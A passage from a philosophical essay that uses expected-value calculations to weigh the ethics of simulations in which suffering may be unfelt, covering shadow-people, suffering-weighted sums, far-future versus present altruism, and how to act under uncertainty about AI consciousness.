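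That assumes the makers would have run the same city anyway. Makers who believe nobody will feel the accidents have much less reason to limit them. Suppose they include ten times as much apparent suffering, and the false memories still reduce the value of each life by only 5 units. If the skipping fails, each person's life is worth 100 − 600 = −500. The expected total is then 0.9 × 95,000 − 0.1 × 500,000 = 35,500, which is worse than the total for the original city, where everybody felt the suffering.

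The makers' software could also make a worse mistake and skip everyone's good moments while leaving the suffering, for a total of −60,000. Even a 1% chance of this would reduce the expected value of the skipped city by 1,550. Saad mentions a similar mistake at OpenAI, which once accidentally trained a language model to produce negative text because of a flipped sign, while its developers were asleep.

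### Giving suffering more weight

Many people think that a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of pleasure. The table shows how the totals change.

| City | Plain sum | Suffering counts double | Suffering counts ten times | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything felt | 40,000 | −20,000 | −500,000 | −60,000 |
| Suffering skipped | 95,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | −5,000 |
| Suffering skipped, 10% chance of failure | 89,500 | 79,000 | −5,000 | −10,500 |
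| All zombies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One conscious person | 40 | −20 | −500 | −60 |

Someone who counts suffering twice as much as pleasure should think it better not to create the ordinary city. If the skipping is certain to work, the city remains worth creating until suffering counts 20 times as much as pleasure. With a 10% chance of failure, that limit falls to about 9.5 times. People who give suffering a lot of weight therefore have the most to gain from skipping, but they should also demand the most evidence that it works.

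If only suffering counts, the zombie city ranks first, tied with an empty hard drive. The skipped city is then bad because its false memories cause distress, even though every life in it contains 20 times as much good as bad. By the same standard, it would be wrong to create a blissful city in which one person will stub a toe, a conclusion most people would find very hard to accept.

### Counting desires and deception

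The ledger so far gives no weight to whether people's beliefs are true. If we subtract d units per person for being wrong about their own past, the skipped city is still better than the ordinary one as long as d is less than 55.

Counting deception makes more difference to the woman who is alone. On a hedonistic sum, her life is worth 100 − 60 = 40 whether or not her husband exists. Dainton recalls Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked. Nozick thought few people would choose to enter it permanently. Suppose half of the woman's 100 units of good come from love and friendship, and these count for nothing if nobody loves her back. Her life is then worth 50 − 60 = −10.

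Dainton thinks Nozick's example counts only against passive simulations, in which a program decides everything the subject will think and do. If people make their own choices and deal with others who do the same, he sees no reason why their lives should be worth less than ordinary ones. But skipping makes a life partly passive. This hardly matters when the makers skip a few seconds of screaming, but it matters much more when they skip months of a prisoner's torture, because a script will have decided whether he betrayed his friends, and he will remember it as his own decision.

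On views that count desires even without consciousness, the zombie city may have positive or negative value, depending on whether its inhabitants get what they want.

### What an inhabitant owes to possible shadow-people

A passer-by who hears a woman scream on an icy step can't tell whether she is a shadow-person. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argues that people should base their decisions on a weighted average of the worlds they might be in. He imagines a one-night simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run so that a visitor from the future can attend. It contains only the guests and perhaps a few people visible from the building. If the visitor goes for a walk, people in the street might replace the guests. A guest who knew this would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because "there is no Ethiopia" in that simulation.

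Nobody knows anything that specific about their own situation. But Hanson thinks distant people might be recordings or generated from statistics, and some members of a crowd might be simple programs that mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. He therefore advises people to care less about others.

He is right that the possibility should make some difference, but the difference is probably tiny. If the passer-by thinks there is a 0.2% chance that he is alone among shadow-people, helping the woman is worth 99.8% of what it would otherwise be. Living in a simulation isn't enough to make her a shadow-person, because, as Philosophy Now's *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation* points out, simulated people may still have negative feelings.

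The discount might be larger for people far away, whom a simulator could more easily leave out. Tomasik thinks this may be the first good justification for giving slightly more weight to people nearby. But suppose there is a 5% chance that strangers abroad are shadow-people and no chance that the neighbours are. A donation that would relieve 20 times as much suffering abroad as at home if none of them were shadow-people would still relieve 19 times as much in expectation.

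Tomasik also argues that someone with many copies should think of himself as all of them at once. Some copies of the passer-by may be alone, while others stand next to a woman in agony. If they all reason the same way, they will all make the same choice, so if he walked on, he would also be abandoning the real women. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even though everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because if he is right, his actions matter a lot.

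That is a good reason not to ignore the scream, but it doesn't cancel Hanson's discount. Suppose the woman is real for only one of the passer-by's 100 copies. If all 100 stop for a minute, they use 100 minutes in total and get one real woman an ambulance. That is worthwhile if the ambulance is worth more than 100 minutes of his time, and the same condition applies to a single man who thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman is real. He should clearly stop in both cases. At those odds, however, he should not give up a year of his own life to give her another ten.

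### Helping now or influencing the far future

Some people who want to do as much good as they can try to influence the far future, because it could contain vastly more people than the present. Tomasik argues that simulations weaken the case for this. Most simulations are probably short, since the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. In a short simulation, work on the far future achieves nothing, but relieving suffering now helps in every copy of the world. He compares the two as follows:

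value of far-future work ÷ value of short-term work = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N is the amount the far future could contain. E/N may be below 10⁻³⁰. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future, where some emotions may be extremely intense, and D is a discount for how hard it is to influence anything so far away. F is roughly the share of all far-future experience that occurs in well-populated simulations of planets like ours, whose inhabitants have not yet spread into space.

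Tomasik sets T at 10,000 and D at one in 1,000. If there are no such simulations, F is 0, and with E/N at 10⁻³⁰, far-future work is 10³¹ times as valuable as helping now. With his estimate of one in a million for F, the ratio falls to about 10 million. All of these numbers are guesses, though, and if T were 1 and F were 1%, helping now would be ten times as valuable as far-future work.

Me-simulations don't affect this comparison in the same way. Someone alone in one has no far future to influence and nobody nearby to help, so both kinds of work are worthless. Simulations with only a few people reduce the value of helping now as well, because there are fewer people to help.

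Unfelt suffering would strengthen the case for far-future work. If the makers of short simulations skipped 90% of the suffering in them, relieving apparent suffering there would do a tenth as much good. This is equivalent to dividing F by ten, so with Tomasik's other estimates unchanged, the ratio would rise from 10 million to 100 million.

The makers might also end a simulation without warning. Saad points out that even a small, constant risk of this lowers the expected value of the far future. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the world has about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, but less than a one-in-20,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

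### People in rare simulations

Suppose a cruel simulator runs a trillion pleasant copies of the city and one in which she tortures everyone. She might defend herself by saying that an inhabitant who doesn't know which copy they are in has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being tortured, and that people take bigger risks whenever they cross a road.

But if there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that anyone will be tortured, almost certainly nobody will be, whereas in the simulator's case 1,000 people definitely are. Adding pleasant cities makes the victims a smaller share of the population without reducing their suffering. Even if the happiness elsewhere outweighs that suffering, the simulator could have kept all the happiness and left out the torture.

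Tomasik describes, without endorsing, a more technical reason for discounting simulated people. Some people propose giving a person less weight if picking her out from everyone who exists takes a longer description. The description of a woman on the original Earth might need only a planet and a birth number, while that of her simulated copy also needs the number of the simulation. In one common version of this rule, each extra binary digit halves the person's weight. Picking out one of 1,000 simulations takes about ten digits, so each copy would count about a thousandth as much, and running the same agony 1,000 times would be about as bad as running it once.

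This rule makes a person's importance depend on how long a description is needed to locate her. A woman in flat 1204 of a tower block may need a longer description than a lighthouse keeper, but her broken leg matters just as much. Tomasik adds that the rule would also reduce the weight of many people in the far future, so it isn't clear which kind of work it favours.

### What makers should do when they cannot tell

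People who run simulations may cause suffering without realising it. Saad thinks that if technological progress continues over the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he puts the chance that people will run many of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious at about 40%. Together, these figures imply about a 24% chance that both will happen. One of his examples is a future strategy game whose soldiers really suffer when they die in battle.

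*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues for presuming that AI systems are not conscious unless there is compelling evidence that they are, and holds that human-like behavior is not enough. That seems right for a scripted scream, but the presumption can mean ignoring a large expected harm. Suppose a war game has 1,000 soldiers who, if conscious, would each feel 10 units of good and 60 of suffering. If there is a 10% chance that they are conscious, the expected total is −5,000, but a maker who presumes that they feel nothing will count it as 0.

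*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) instead recommends taking a realistic possibility of sentience into account as a precaution, following the reasoning that informed the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. It adds that millions of copies of an AI system could exist at once. A million copies of the war game would have a million times the expected harm of one.

McClelland (2026) objects in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that precaution requires a threshold probability, and that nobody can estimate the probability of consciousness well enough to say whether a system is above it. Different theories look for different signs of consciousness, and it is unclear whether those signs are evidence of consciousness in a machine. Metzinger's proposal to stop developing any AI that might be conscious doesn't avoid this problem, because people also disagree about which systems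 might be.

McClelland suggests asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they don't, whether or not they are conscious. Likewise, a system with no state that would feel bad can't suffer, even if it is conscious. He therefore recommends not building systems with states that would feel good or bad.

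Whoever simulates the woman's accident on the icy step doesn't have to prove that her stand-in is unconscious, as long as it has no state that would feel bad if it were conscious. A recording of a scream meets this condition, but a copy of her brain's processes with only the experience supposedly removed doesn't, because the copy would be in agony if the makers had failed to remove it.

McClelland's advice is too strict for the city as a whole. It would rule out joy as well as pain, leaving only zombies and Vulcans. The total would then be 0 instead of 95,000. McClelland is writing about AI systems, which may be just as useful without joy or pain, though he admits that avoiding these states could hold back progress. Makers who want happy inhabitants should apply his test only to the stand-ins.

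The test can also be hard to carry out. If a language model writes what the woman tells the ambulance crew, it may have states like her distress, or it may only have learnt from human writing how distressed people talk. McClelland acknowledges this difficulty but expects ordinary research to make progress on it, though not on consciousness. He may be too optimistic, because researchers learn which states feel bad mainly from beings they already believe to be conscious.

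### A future full of zombies

Makers could also fall into the opposite mistake and think that people are enjoying their lives when nobody feels anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the switch in the skipped city turns off everyone's experience for good at the start. The expected total is then 0.9 × 95,000 = 85,500, compared with 89,500 if the 10% risk is that the switch never turns experience off. On a plain sum, losing all experience is worse than feeling all the suffering, because these people's lives would be worth living even if they felt all of it. If suffering counts double, the order is reversed, with an expected total of 81,000 when the risk is losing all experience and 79,000 when it is feeling all the suffering.

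The same mistake could affect all of humanity. In one of Saad's scenarios, pollution and engineered diseases make it dangerous to go outside, so people transfer their memories and personalities into digital minds. Within a few centuries no biological humans are left, and their digital successors don't regard this as a tragedy. They may be right if they are conscious. But if they aren't, nobody is left to enjoy their virtual worlds. This would have been very hard to notice in time, because everyone who transferred would have told their families that they felt wonderful, which would have encouraged the families to follow.

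Saad writes that a galaxy full of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as human extinction. People who care only about preventing suffering would disagree, since nobody in that galaxy would suffer. Most other people would consider it an enormous loss, even if every machine claimed to be happy.

Saad suggests hedging by creating both biological and digital paradises. Suppose that a given amount of resources produces 1 unit of value if used for biological people, and 10 if used for digital people who turn out to be conscious. If there is a 50% chance that digital people are conscious, using everything for them has an expected value of 5 units, and dividing the resources equally has an expected value of 3. Saad says that a mixture might be best in expectation, but in a simple calculation like this one, it can never beat the better of the two options. Dividing the resources equally gives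 up 2 units of expected value to avoid a 50% chance that nobody in the future feels anything.
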